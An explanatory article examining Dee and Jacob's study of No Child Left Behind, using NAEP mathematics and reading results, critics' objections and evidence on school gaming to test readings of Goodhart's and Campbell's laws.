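# Dee and Jacob's Study of No Child Left Behind as Evidence on Goodhart's Law

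## The school law, its tests, and the warnings of Campbell and Goodhart

No Child Left Behind (NCLB), a US federal law, threatened schools with sanctions over their pupils' scores on state tests. The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) reported in *The impact of No Child Left Behind on student achievement* that the law raised mathematics scores on a separate national test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP has no consequences for pupils or schools, so schools had little reason to manipulate it.

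The result bears on the view, held by many people and usually called Campbell's law or Goodhart's law, that rewarding a measure makes it a worse measure. School testing has been a stock example since Campbell himself used it. Researchers in artificial intelligence have taken up the same laws because, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out, training a deep learning system means, by definition, improving a measure. In these terms, the state test score was the proxy, which officials measured and rewarded, and pupils' command of the subject was the goal. Gaming means raising the proxy by methods that do nothing for the goal, and schools did some of that under NCLB too. Arguments about these laws often rest on anecdote because nobody has a second measure of the goal that was left out of the reward scheme, but in this case there was one.

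### What the law required

President George W. Bush signed NCLB in January 2002. Before then, districts often decided for themselves what to test, usually in only a few grades, and school leaders used the results unevenly, according to Jacob's later review of the evidence, *The Changing Federal Role in School Accountability*.

Under NCLB, a state that wanted federal Title I money for the schooling of disadvantaged children had to write academic standards, build tests to match them, and define basic, proficient and advanced work. By the 2005–06 school year, it had to test pupils in mathematics and reading every year from grade 3 to grade 8, roughly ages 8 to 14. Each state chose its own tests and pass mark.

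Schools were judged on the share of their pupils who reached "proficient". *Sec. 1111. State Plans*, the part of the act on standards and accountability, required each state to use its 2001–02 results to set a starting percentage. This could be no lower than the proficient share in the state's weakest group of pupils or at the school one-fifth of the way up the state ranking, whichever was higher. The target then had to rise in equal steps to 100 percent by 2014. A state that started at 40 percent and chose six steps, for example, would raise its target by ten points each time.

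A school made "adequate yearly progress" only if every group of pupils in it met the year's targets. The groups were all pupils together, pupils from poor families, pupils from each major racial and ethnic group, pupils with disabilities and pupils with limited English. Groups too small for reliable statistics did not count. Mathematics and reading had separate targets, so a school with four large enough subgroups, plus its pupils as a whole, had ten targets to meet, and missing one was normally enough to fail. Under the "safe harbor" rule, a group that fell short could still pass if the share of its pupils below proficient had dropped by a tenth since the previous year, for example from 40 percent to 36 percent, and the group had also improved on another indicator, such as graduation or attendance. The school also had to test at least 95 percent of each group, which limited how many weak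 pupils it could keep away on test day.

Schools that took Title I money were subject to sanctions that grew heavier with repeated failure. If a school missed its targets two years in a row, the district had to put it into "school improvement". Its pupils could then move to another public school in the district, with priority for the lowest-achieving children from poor families. The school had three months to write a two-year plan and had to spend at least a tenth of its Title I funds on staff training. Continued failure led to "corrective action" and eventually to "restructuring", a complete reorganisation of the school. Publishing each school's results and attaching possible sanctions to them is usually called consequential accountability.

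Discontent grew as the required percentages rose, and by 2012 nearly every state had obtained a waiver. Congress replaced NCLB in 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which kept the tests and the public reporting but dropped the yearly targets for all schools. The new law instead required states to concentrate on a small number of persistently weak schools.

Such laws are a response to what economists call the principal-agent problem. Parents and policymakers (the principals) want children to learn certain things, but they depend on teachers and heads (the agents), whose daily work they cannot watch. Jacob gives the examples of a teacher who spends more time on art or social studies than policymakers would like, and a head who puts off removing an ineffective teacher because the process is slow and awkward. Tests give parents and policymakers a way to monitor schools, and sanctions give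 schools a reason to care about the results.

But the school then has a reason to care about the test, which only partly matches what parents want. A head under pressure can deal with the ineffective teacher, or can do something easier, such as cutting time for untested subjects, building lessons around the questions most likely to come up, or moving weak pupils into exempt programmes.

### Why state scores needed a check

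A rise in scores on a high-stakes test, one whose results bring rewards or sanctions, is ambiguous. Pupils may know more mathematics, they may know no more mathematics but be more familiar with the question types the state uses most, or the school may have changed which pupils sat the test. A pass mark adds to the ambiguity. In a hypothetical school of 100 pupils, 50 are proficient and ten more score two marks below the pass mark. If teachers drill those ten until each gains two marks, the proficient share rises from 50 to 60 percent, while the school's average rises by a fifth of a mark. Readers of the published percentage could not tell this school from one where everybody improved.

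NAEP avoids most of this because it is a low-stakes test that the federal government gives to a random sample of pupils. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Educational Testing*, NCLB required every state with a Title I grant to take part in the reading and mathematics tests in grades 4 and 8, every two years and at federal expense. Federal officials may not use the results to reward or punish pupils, teachers, schools or districts, and anyone who leaks secure questions risks a felony charge. A teacher therefore has little to gain from coaching pupils for NAEP and little material to coach them with. The test also covers its subjects broadly, and it is the same everywhere, so researchers can use it to compare states. Comparing the states' own pass rates would mean very little, because the states set what Jacob calls "wildly different standards" for proficiency.

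NAEP is still only a measure of learning. It covers a few grades and a limited set of questions, and pupils can leave questions blank because they know the result will not affect them. A change in effort could therefore move the scores without any change in knowledge. If schools taught test-taking habits that help on any test, some of a NAEP gain would not reflect learning either. A state might also teach topics well that NAEP hardly touches, and then real learning would raise only the state score. A gap between the two tests is therefore evidence of score inflation, the part of a rise that does not reflect greater command of the subject, but it does not give the exact amount.

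### What Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern wrote

The American psychologist Donald Campbell wanted governments to test their social programmes by experiment. In a mid-1970s essay on how to do this, he stated what he called pessimistic laws, "at least for the U.S. scene". He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to falsify it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt" the part of social life it was supposed to track.

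Both halves of Campbell's claim are comparative. He said that the danger grows with use, not that every indicator in use is worthless or that the process it monitors always ends up worse than it would have been without one. One of his examples is also a comparison. In Chicago, he observed, people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census, although the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. His explanation was that votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made no use of the census until recently. He called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal".

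Campbell was blunter about schools, where he dropped the qualifier "more apt", and this passage fits NCLB most closely. He thought achievement tests may be valuable indicators where teachers teach normally and aim at general competence. Once scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and also distort education in undesirable ways. His example was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors were paid according to pupils' score gains and turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. But distortion need not mean a net loss, since a school can teach fractions in a cramped and tedious way and still make pupils better at them. Campbell also noted that an outside evaluator caught the Texarkana contractors. He wanted institutions to build in checks of that kind, and NAEP comes close to being one.

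The warning from Charles Goodhart, a British economist, concerned monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the definition of money that had followed national income most steadily until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the definitions the banks had chosen. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later described this in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018) as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation, and referred readers to *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), his paper on the British experience, for the original.

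Goodhart's sentence is about a correlation. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that such regularities are genuine but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. When the institutions change, people change what they do. In the school case, the regularity is the link between a pupil's state test score and what the pupil knows, which teachers and researchers observed mostly under milder pressure than NCLB brought. Goodhart also made a less quoted point, that authorities that have set a target like to show success and may ignore it when those they regulate manipulate the numbers. A state that had promised Washington steady progress, and that wrote its own test and set its own pass mark, had the same temptation.

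The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is more categorical than Goodhart's version, which includes the words "tend to". Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes between students less well the more everyone expects to get one. Her statement is only about the measure, so it leaves open whether the students learned more or less in the meantime.

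### Two readings and what they predict

People nevertheless take these laws to mean two different things. On the moderate reading, a proxy becomes less trustworthy once someone rewards it, whether or not the goal also improves. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses Goodhart's law this way when it argues that an AI system's benchmark score becomes a weaker guide to its underlying capability once developers optimise for the benchmark.

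The strong reading is that rewarding a proxy brings no gain in the goal, or harms it. Two technical papers make similar claims. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes people using a metric so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates cases where over-optimising is useless for the true goal from cases where it does damage. Both papers concern over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy past the point where the goal stops improving and begins to fall. Unlike the strong reading, they leave room for real gains before that point.

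For NCLB, both readings allow state scores to rise, and they part company over NAEP. Suppose that the law raises a state's own mathematics scores by 10 points, that NAEP uses the same scale, and that all the figures are effects of the law, with whatever would have happened anyway already subtracted. (In practice that subtraction is the hard part.) Three possible results for NAEP are:

| State test | NAEP | Strong reading | Moderate reading |
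|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | fits | fits |
| +10 | +4 | does not fit | fits |
| +10 | −3 | fits | fits |

If NAEP scores don't change, none of the gain on the state test carried over, and the most likely explanation is coaching. If NAEP scores fall by 3 points, coaching has replaced teaching that used to work. If they rise by 4 points, pupils have learned something real, but a parent who believed the state's figure would still overestimate the gain by 6 points, allowing for differences in content between the two tests.

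The moderate reading fits every row because it predicts only a gap. NAEP scores would count against it only if they consistently rose by about 10 as well wherever the pressure was high. The strong reading is easier to refute, because a NAEP gain that the law clearly caused is enough to disprove it as a general rule.

On the moderate reading, the loss of trust also has a practical effect that averages don't show. Suppose two schools each gain 10 points on the state test, but one gain reflects 8 points of real learning and the other reflects none. Their real learning averages 4 points, as in the middle row, and an official who had only the state scores would praise both schools equally.

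A gain of 4 in mathematics also does not measure what happened in other subjects. If a school found the extra hours for mathematics by cutting history, its pupils may have lost in history what they gained in mathematics. Campbell's remark about distorting the process would then hold for that school, even though the strong reading had failed for the tested subject.

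## The case that pressure raised learning

NAEP mathematics scores rose after 2002, but they had been rising before then, and schools faced other changes at about the same time. Dee and Jacob mention new teaching standards that the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics adopted in 2000, a federal reading programme worth more than $750 million, and a recession that may have held scores down. To attribute any of the rise to NCLB, they needed to compare with schools that went through the same years without the law, but no public school did, because NCLB applied to all of them at once.

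Dee and Jacob got around this by comparing states where the law changed a lot with states where it changed little. By their count, 30 states had introduced consequential accountability of their own before NCLB, from Illinois in 1992 to Alaska in 2001. Some state officials complained that the federal law "needlessly duplicates" what they already had. Sanctions were new in the remaining states, so if sanctions affect learning, NAEP scores should have shifted more there after 2002.

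Two earlier studies of the state systems, as Dee and Jacob summarise them, gave some reason to expect a gain. Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb (2002) scored each state from 1 to 5 on the strength of its accountability policy. NAEP mathematics results grew faster between 1996 and 2000 in the higher-scoring states, particularly among Black and Hispanic eighth-graders. Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond (2005) compared each state's eighth-graders with its fourth-graders of four years earlier. Gains were larger where states had introduced sanctions, although not detectably so for Black pupils. Publishing results without sanctions made no detectable difference. But these states had chosen their policies, and a state determined to improve its schools might have introduced sanctions and better teaching together. That explanation for the gains is weaker for NCLB, which imposed sanctions on states that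 had not chosen them.

### How the comparison works

Dee and Jacob's method, a comparative interrupted time series, compares how far each group of states departs from its own earlier trend. Suppose that by 2007 the states with new sanctions are 9 points above their old trend line, and the states that already had sanctions are 3 points above theirs. The 3 points are attributed to whatever affected all the states, such as the economy or the new teaching standards, and the other 6 are the estimated effect of the law.

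The regression puts this into one equation:

Yₛₜ = β₀ + β₁YEARₜ + β₂NCLBₜ + β₃SINCEₜ + β₄(Tₛ × YEARₜ) + β₅(Tₛ × NCLBₜ) + β₆(Tₛ × SINCEₜ) + β₇Xₛₜ + μₛ + εₛₜ

Y is the average NAEP score of state s in year t. YEAR is a running count of years. NCLB is 0 before the law and 1 from the school year 2002–03. SINCE counts years under the law, so it is 1 for the 2003 test and 5 for the 2007 test. T, the treatment, measures how new sanctions were to the state. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a state with no earlier sanctions and 0 for a state that had them. X stands for things that changed within states, such as the share of pupils excluded from NAEP. The term μ stands for permanent differences between states, and ε for random error.

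For the comparison states, β₁ is the old trend, β₂ is any jump when the law began, and β₃ is any change in yearly growth afterwards. β₄ allows for a different starting trend in the states where sanctions were new. The law's effect is measured by β₅, the extra jump in those states (the level shift), and β₆, their extra growth per year (the trend shift). By 2007 the trend shift has built up for five years, so the total effect is β₅ + 5β₆. In one version for fourth-grade mathematics, β₅ is 4.44 points and β₆ is 0.755, so the total is 4.44 + 5 × 0.755 = 8.2 points.

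All this depends on the assumption, which nobody can test directly, that without NCLB both groups would have departed from their trends by the same amount.

In earlier drafts, Dee and Jacob compared public schools with Catholic schools, which NCLB hardly touched. Fourth-grade mathematics scores jumped in public schools in 2003 but not in Catholic ones, a result favourable to the law. However, Dee and Jacob decided that they could not separate the law's effects from those of the Catholic sexual abuse scandal. The *Boston Globe* began publishing its reports on abuse by priests in January 2002, two days before Bush signed the act. Catholic enrolment fell by nearly 10 percent between 2002 and 2004, and by another 7 percent in the next two years. Classes became smaller, and the parents who stayed were better educated on average, both of which could have raised Catholic scores and hidden a benefit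 of NCLB. The damage to trust within the schools could have lowered scores and exaggerated any benefit.

### The mathematics estimates

Even among states, the choice of comparison group matters. Twelve of the 30 early adopters introduced sanctions only between 1999 and 2001. If sanctions work, scores in those states were probably still responding to their own new policies when NCLB arrived, and using them as a comparison makes the law look weaker than it was. Dee and Jacob therefore tried three definitions of treatment, with these effects by 2007:

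| Definition of treatment | States (grade 4 / grade 8) | Grade 4 mathematics | Grade 8 mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanctions before NCLB | 39 / 38 | 4.7 points (0.15 SD) | 0.7 points (0.02 SD) |
| No sanctions before NCLB, leaving out the 1999–2001 adopters | 24 / 23 | 8.2 points (0.26 SD) | 5.3 points (0.14 SD) |
| Number of years without sanctions | 39 / 38 | 7.2 points (0.23 SD) | 3.7 points (0.10 SD) |

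The estimates in the top row come from the 2009 working paper, and the November 2010 version omits them. Leaving out the late adopters deals with the bias, but it discards 15 states and relies on a somewhat arbitrary cut-off year. Dee and Jacob preferred to count the years a state had gone without sanctions since 1991–92, because this keeps every state and gives a late adopter like Vermont a treatment value close to the 11 given to states with no sanctions before NCLB.

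The 7.2 points are the effect for such a state relative to one that adopted in 1997, the average year. The formula is 6β₅ + 30β₆, or 6 × 0.647 + 30 × 0.112. It uses a gap of six years between the two states, but the paper's examples of the coding suggest five, which would make the effect about 6 points. Pupils' scores had a standard deviation of 31 points, so the effect size is 7.2 ÷ 31 = 0.23, the figure in Dee and Jacob's published abstract. The working paper's abstract had 0.22.

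*Evaluating NCLB* (2010), Dee and Jacob's account for general readers in Education Next, puts a year's normal progress at about 12 points and the gap between Black and white fourth-graders at about 30. An effect of 7.2 points is thus about three-fifths of a year's progress, or a quarter of the gap. The margin of error is wide, however, as the standard error of 2.24 implies a 95 percent interval from roughly 3 to 12 points.

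The case is weaker for eighth-graders. The 5.3-point estimate is statistically significant, but the preferred estimate, 3.7 points, is not (p = 0.12). The evidence is firmer for lower-scoring students, with the share of eighth-graders reaching NAEP's "basic" level rising by about 6 percentage points.

### Who gained, and in which topics

An average gain in fourth grade could come from schools drilling the pupils just below the pass mark. The gains by percentile don't look like that:

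| Percentile of fourth-grade mathematics scores | 10th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect by 2007 (points) | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Scores rose among pupils both well below and well above the states' pass marks. The gains extended to the 10th percentile, which before the law was 186 points in states without sanctions, while no state's pass mark was below about 200 on the NAEP scale. The share of pupils who reached NAEP's "proficient" level, a higher bar than almost any state's own, rose by 5.6 percentage points from 21 percent.

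The results for subgroups of pupils are less precise because fewer states have the data. In fourth grade the effect was 5.8 points for white pupils and 11.4 for Hispanic pupils, and boys and girls gained equally. For Black pupils it was 4.9 points and not significant when states were weighted equally, but 14.6 and significant when they were weighted by enrolment, so the benefit may have been greater where more Black pupils lived. Pupils who qualified for subsidised lunches gained more than those who did not. In eighth grade girls gained 6.3 points and boys almost nothing. The largest estimate, 20 points for Hispanic eighth-graders, rests on 16 states and falls to 8.2 when they are weighted by enrolment, so it is evidence of a gain of unknown size.

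NAEP also reports five mathematics topics separately. In fourth grade all five improved: algebra and number by 0.26 SD each, data analysis by 0.22, geometry by 0.17 and measurement by 0.16. If schools had only had students practice a few kinds of question, the gains might have been confined to one or two topics. In eighth grade the gain was clear only in data analysis (0.16 SD).

Science scores partly address the worry that schools improved in mathematics by neglecting other subjects. Dee and Jacob found no significant overall change in science scores in either grade, and could rule out a loss of more than about 0.1 SD. This evidence is weak because it includes only one round of science results after the law (2005) and, for fourth grade, only one before it (2000). It also does not cover history, art or music.

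### Why the reading result is uncertain

In reading, the preferred estimate for fourth grade is 2.3 points, or 0.06 SD, and is not statistically significant. The 2009 working paper said that NCLB had "no impact" on reading. The later version calls the effect "uncertain", which is the better description.

The method extends a straight line from the years before the law, but fourth-grade reading scores did not follow one. In both groups of states they fell in 1994, were back near their 1992 level in 1998, and jumped in 2002, so a line through them is a poor guide to what would have happened without the law. The estimates therefore depend on which years are included. White pupils show a significant gain of 4.9 points with all the data, but the gain halved and lost its significance when Dee and Jacob used only the tests from 1998 onwards. Even if the straight line is right, the 95 percent interval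 for all pupils runs from about −0.5 to 5 points, which includes both no effect and a gain of 0.14 standard deviations.

Eighth-grade reading had only two rounds of state tests before the law, too few for a dependable trend, and Dee and Jacob moved the results to an appendix. The working paper had reported a significant fall of 14.5 points in Black pupils' scores. Dee and Jacob had no good explanation for the fall and suggested that it might be chance. That is plausible with so little earlier data, but the fall is the only large negative result in the study.

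### Checks on the mathematics result

Another change that affected the two groups of states differently in 2002 could have produced the same pattern. Dee and Jacob checked for this by running their regression on factors that sanctions should not affect or that might explain the gain. States where sanctions were new did not start excluding significantly more pupils from NAEP. Nor did they differ significantly in poverty, household income, employment, or attendance at preschool and full-day kindergarten. The mix of pupils in the schools did change slightly. For example, the share of fourth-graders in public schools fell by about one percentage point. Controlling for a full set of such factors reduced the fourth-grade effect from 7.2 points to 6.7.

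Other changes to the method made little difference. Reclassifying four states whose earlier sanctions were doubtful (Indiana, Kansas, Virginia and Wisconsin) gave an estimate of 5.4 points, and letting each state have its own trend gave 7.2 again.

The date of the law matters much more. Dating it a year earlier makes almost no difference, but this barely tests the result, because there was no state mathematics test between 2000 and 2003. Dating it a year later, so that the 2003 results count as "before", cuts the effect to 3.0 points, or about 0.10 SD, which is still significant. The effect shrinks because about 4.6 of the 7.2 points in the preferred estimate had already appeared in 2003, in tests that pupils took by March of the law's first full school year. That is fast for a change in teaching, though schools had some warning, since both main candidates in the 2000 election supported accountability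 and Bush sent Congress his plan in January 2001. A reader who finds the early jump suspicious can use 3.0 points as the more cautious figure.

The estimate also covers only part of NCLB's effect. It leaves out parts of the law that were new in every state, such as its reading programme and its rules on teachers' qualifications. It applies to the states without earlier sanctions, so if the states with most to gain adopted sanctions first, it understates the average effect of sanctions. It is also too low if NCLB added pressure in the comparison states. And it includes any other changes the new sanctions caused, such as the rise in district spending that Jacob and Dee (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, attribute to the law.

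### Private schools as a comparison

Manyee Wong, Thomas Cook and Peter Steiner reached a similar result in *No Child Left Behind* by comparing public schools with Catholic schools and, separately, with other private schools, which had no scandal in 2002. They accepted that Catholic enrolment had dropped, but found no unusual change in class sizes or racial make-up and concluded that the drop had probably done little damage to the comparison. This does not fully answer Dee and Jacob, whose main evidence of a changed intake was parents' education.

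By 2004, public schools had made significant gains in mathematics relative to Catholic schools on the long-term NAEP, which keeps its content fixed. The gains were 10.9 points in fourth grade and 7.3 in eighth. On the main NAEP, the estimates were also positive, but only the total fourth-grade gain by 2009, 11.0 points, came close to significance. Relative to other private schools, every mathematics estimate was positive, but none was significant unless the researchers dropped an odd result from 1990. They found no reliable effect on reading. National comparisons like these have at most 16 data points, so weak significance is expected, and the agreement in direction is stronger evidence than any single estimate.

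Wong and colleagues also compared states by how hard their pass marks were. A harder pass mark means more schools miss their targets and face sanctions. Mathematics scores rose more in states with harder pass marks, in both grades. This grouping is almost uncorrelated with Dee and Jacob's (−0.05), so it provides a nearly separate test of whether more pressure led to larger gains. Reading improved only in states that had both a hard pass mark and sanctions that were new with NCLB.

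### Texas pupils at age 25

All these studies rely on NAEP, so any fault in it as a measure of learning would affect them all. For *When Does Accountability Work?* (Education Next, 2016), David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks instead followed pupils into adulthood. They studied Texas's 1993 accountability system, which was a model for NCLB and one of the earlier state systems in Dee and Jacob's comparison group.

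Texas rated each high school Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary, largely by the pass rate of its weakest group of pupils in its weakest subject. The pass rate required for an Acceptable rating rose from 25 percent in 1995 to 50 percent in 2000, and the rate for Recognized rose from 70 to 80 percent. A school with similar pupils each year could therefore be safely above a threshold one year and at risk of missing it the next. Deming and colleagues compared year groups within the same school, some from when it was close to a threshold and others from when it was almost certain to be rated Acceptable.

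Where a school risked a Low-Performing rating, its pupils did better. The gains went to those who had failed a state exam in eighth grade:

| Pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of Low-Performing | School within reach of Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 percentage points | −1.8 percentage points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 percentage points | −0.7 percentage points |
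| Yearly earnings at age 25 | about +$300 | −$748 |

The gain in degrees is about 30 percent of the usual rate for these pupils, though it is small in absolute terms. It seems to have come from extra mathematics courses. Pupils in the at-risk schools took more of them, and the effects on degrees and earnings almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for this.

The right-hand column shows that the same policy hurt low scorers in schools that hoped for a Recognized rating. They were 2.4 percentage points more likely to be moved into special education, compared with a usual rate of 2 percent. Their scores then no longer counted towards the rating, and they no longer had to meet the normal graduation requirements. They also took less mathematics. Because these schools had fewer low scorers, their gains and losses across Texas roughly cancelled out.

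Deming and colleagues attribute the difference to what was easiest for each school. The schools at risk of the bottom rating had about 212 pupils in a year group, and nearly half had failed eighth-grade mathematics. That was far too many to exempt, so the schools had to teach them. The schools aiming for Recognized had about 114 pupils in a year group, and about one in six had failed, so reclassifying a handful as having disabilities could be enough to earn the rating. Reclassification was less useful under NCLB, whose targets and testing rule also covered pupils with disabilities.

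## The case that the gains were doubtful or came at too high a price

### The jump in 2003

The economist Helen Ladd thinks the fourth-grade gain came too early to be credible. Well over half of it had appeared by early 2003, in the law's first full school year, and in a comment printed with Jacob and Dee's paper she called so large a jump "highly implausible". The changes Jacob and Dee describe, such as higher spending, take time, although a threat could raise scores that fast if the problem had been lazy teachers who could start working harder at once. What fourth-graders know also depends on what they learned in earlier grades, before the law. The early pressure was light too, because many states left most of the required improvement to the last years before 2014 and the sanctions started small. Ladd would have expected a very small effect in 2003 that grew afterwards.

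Ladd repeated the objection in 2017. Jacob replied in *The Potential and Limits of Federal Policy* (2017) that scores had also grown faster after the jump, particularly among disadvantaged and low-scoring pupils. That faster growth accounts for about 2.7 points of the estimated 7.2-point gain by 2007, close to the 3.0 points that remained when Dee and Jacob treated the law as starting a year later. If Ladd's objection is right, it removes more than half of the estimate but not all of it.

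Ladd also argued that NAEP scores were already rising in the 1990s, so NCLB should not be credited with the continued rise. Jacob replied that the states' own accountability systems had caused part of the earlier rise. In any case, Dee and Jacob's method subtracts each group's earlier trend.

Caroline Hoxby, another economist who commented on the paper, thought the estimates were too low. The comparison states kept strengthening their systems after 2002, for example with better grading of schools and compulsory summer school, so the method may subtract some of the effect it is meant to measure. States that disliked the law could also evade it by choosing a test that nearly all their pupils passed. Hoxby objected to measuring treatment by the date of a state's first sanctions, since Florida, with perhaps the most ambitious system, was a late adopter. She also conceded that nobody could tell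 in which direction the correction for earlier trends was wrong, so her criticism makes the estimate less dependable as well as possibly too small.

### A contrary analysis of the same test

Lee and Reeves (2012), in *Revisiting the Impact of NCLB High-Stakes School Accountability, Capacity, and Resources*, also compared states' NAEP trends, using results up to 2009 and weighting the states to allow for differences that existed before the law. But they found no "sustainable and generalizable" effect of high-stakes accountability, and progress was uneven across grades, subjects and groups of pupils. Improving scores and narrowing gaps were associated with states' long-standing strength in teaching and teacher resources, but rigorous standards and faithful implementation of NCLB did not show the same association.

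Jacob had three complaints about this analysis. It left out the terms that control for permanent differences between states. It measured how faithfully states carried out the law using data from after the law began, when a state's results could already have influenced how it carried out the law. And it discussed grades and subjects with too little data from before the law for the method to work. Jacob was defending his own study, but he and Dee also applied the last complaint to their own reading results.

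The two studies also conflict less than they appear to. Lee and Reeves's conclusion allows for a gain in fourth-grade mathematics alone, because such a gain is not "generalizable." The studies disagree more directly about whether the gain lasted. Jacob and Dee report that adding the 2009 results did not change their basic pattern.

### Sanctions came with money

Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2012), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, applied the same comparison of states to school budgets. They found that NCLB raised district spending by about $570 per pupil a year, or 6.8 percent of the average before the law, with about $430 going to teaching. The estimated rise in federal revenue was only $42 per pupil and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so states and districts had to provide most of the money. Teachers' pay and benefits rose by around $5,000 a year, although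 that estimate is imprecise, and the share of teachers with a master's degree rose by almost 6 percentage points from 41 percent. Class sizes did not change detectably.

The mathematics gain therefore reflects whatever districts and states did in response to the threat of sanctions, including paying for more teaching. Sarah Schwartz (2026) interviewed Anjanette McNeely, a Utah teacher, for *The U.S. Is in a ‘Learning Recession.’ Is NCLB’s End to Blame?* McNeely came back in 2009 to a school that was close to missing its targets. The district had hired tutors, consultants and stronger administrators, and she learned there to collect data and adjust her lessons to it. A school under the same threat but without the money might have had little choice but to coach students for the test.

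Ladd concluded that there is "no free lunch", and that accountability cannot be expected to raise achievement without funding. She compared NCLB with Massachusetts, which more than doubled its school funding over ten years from 1993 and combined accountability with new standards, teacher training and early childhood programmes. Mathematics scores there rose by 19 points in both grades between 2000 and 2007. But the comparison makes Massachusetts look better than it should, because the 19 points include whatever raised scores across the country, which Dee and Jacob excluded from their 7.2-point estimate.

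Jacob and Dee thought the extra spending was probably worthwhile. By their rough calculation, the fourth-grade gain is worth at least $13,300 per pupil in later earnings, valued at age nine, while eight years of extra spending cost about $4,560. But the $13,300 figure depends on the gain lasting and on all 7.2 points being real. With the more cautious estimate of 3.0 points, the benefit drops to about $5,500, not much more than the cost.

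### Cheating, exclusion and coaching

Much of the evidence on gaming comes from city and state systems that predate NCLB. Jacob's review cites studies in which schools moved pupils into special education, where their scores did not count, or disciplined low scorers so that they missed testing. Schools also served high-calorie food on test day to boost performance, and some staff changed pupils' answers. Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 4 to 5 percent of Chicago elementary classrooms each year. Dan Goldhaber's *A Gloomy Perspective on High-Stakes Testing* (2018) cites this figure to dispute the claim that cheating has become widespread.

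Daniel Koretz, a testing expert at Harvard, makes this case in *The Testing Charade* (2017), which argues that test-based accountability has failed. In *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, a reply to Goldhaber, he points out that Jacob and Levitt expected their method to miss some cheating and that their data come from before NCLB. In a Kentucky study, between 9 and 36 percent of teachers reported various forms of cheating in their own schools. Koretz and a coauthor also found press reports of confirmed cheating in about 20 districts and of suspicious scores in about 200. These counts are a minimum, and nobody knows the national rate, because most of the country's 13,000 districts do not seriously monitor for cheating.

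NCLB made some of the worst practices harder, which Jacob attributes to stricter test security and the rule that schools test 95 percent of pupils. Coaching remained easy, and it was already common before the law. In a 2001 national survey, about 36 percent of elementary teachers in states with high-stakes tests reported spending more than 30 hours a year on test preparation, compared with 12 percent in states where the tests had few consequences. Under NCLB, school staff in California, Georgia and Pennsylvania told RAND Corporation researchers that they had narrowed the curriculum and emphasised test preparation.

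Pupils typically do much better on high-stakes tests than on low-stakes tests of the same subject. After Chicago introduced accountability, its mathematics and reading scores rose relative to other cities in the region, but younger pupils made no similar gain on a state test without stakes. New York required pupils to pass its Regents exams to graduate. More of them passed, but NAEP scores in the same subjects did not change, according to Sparks (2011), in *Panel Finds Few Learning Gains From Testing Movement*.

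These cases are a good reason to distrust the states' own figures, but changing answer sheets or serving larger breakfasts on the day of the state test cannot explain a gain on NAEP.

### Pupils near the pass mark

Critics call it educational triage when schools concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark and neglect the rest. According to Jacob and Dee's summary, Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach (2010) found this pattern in Chicago after NCLB began. Scores rose for pupils near the pass mark but stayed the same or fell for the weakest pupils. In Washington state, John Krieg (2008) found that both the strongest and the weakest pupils did worse when their school faced possible sanctions.

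Other studies have found evidence against triage. Dale Ballou and Matthew Springer used a low-stakes test in seven states where some grades counted towards a school's rating a year or more before others. For example, if fourth-grade mathematics counted one year and fifth-grade mathematics did not, they could compare the two grades within the same school. Scores rose modestly in the grades that counted, particularly among lower-performing pupils. Jacob's review lists three studies that find triage and seven that find none, including one by Ladd and a coauthor.

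The kind of test may explain some of the conflict. Studies that use low-stakes tests usually find no triage, which Jacob attributes to the extra attention to pupils near the pass mark being coaching for the state test. Dee and Jacob's percentile results are also evidence against triage being typical under NCLB. They don't rule out serious neglect in particular cities, and it appears to have occurred in Chicago.

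### A small average effect

In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed 15 test-based incentive programmes, including NCLB, high-school exit exams and bonuses for teachers. For incentives aimed at schools, it relied on a synthesis of 14 studies of the earlier state systems and two studies of NCLB. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the average effect on NAEP across subjects and grades was about 0.08 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. The effect was strongest in fourth-grade mathematics. Exit exams lowered the graduation rate by about 2 percentage points.

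The figure of 0.08 is about a third of Dee and Jacob's 0.23, but the two are compatible. Averaging their estimates for both subjects and both grades, including a statistically insignificant fall of roughly 0.06 SD in eighth-grade reading, also gives about 0.08. The 0.23 is for the grade and subject where the law worked best, so 0.08 is a better guide to its effect on overall achievement. Neither gain comes close to meeting NCLB's goal of making every child proficient.

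Members and outsiders drew different lessons from the review. Koretz, who sat on the committee, called the benefits "pretty disappointing" for the effort. Michael Hout, its chair, agreed that the 0.08 effect was disappointing but noted that it was larger than any the committee had found for incentives aimed at individual pupils. Eric Hanushek, whose study had favoured sanctions, told Education Week (2011) that some form of accountability was "undoubtedly useful" but needed careful design.

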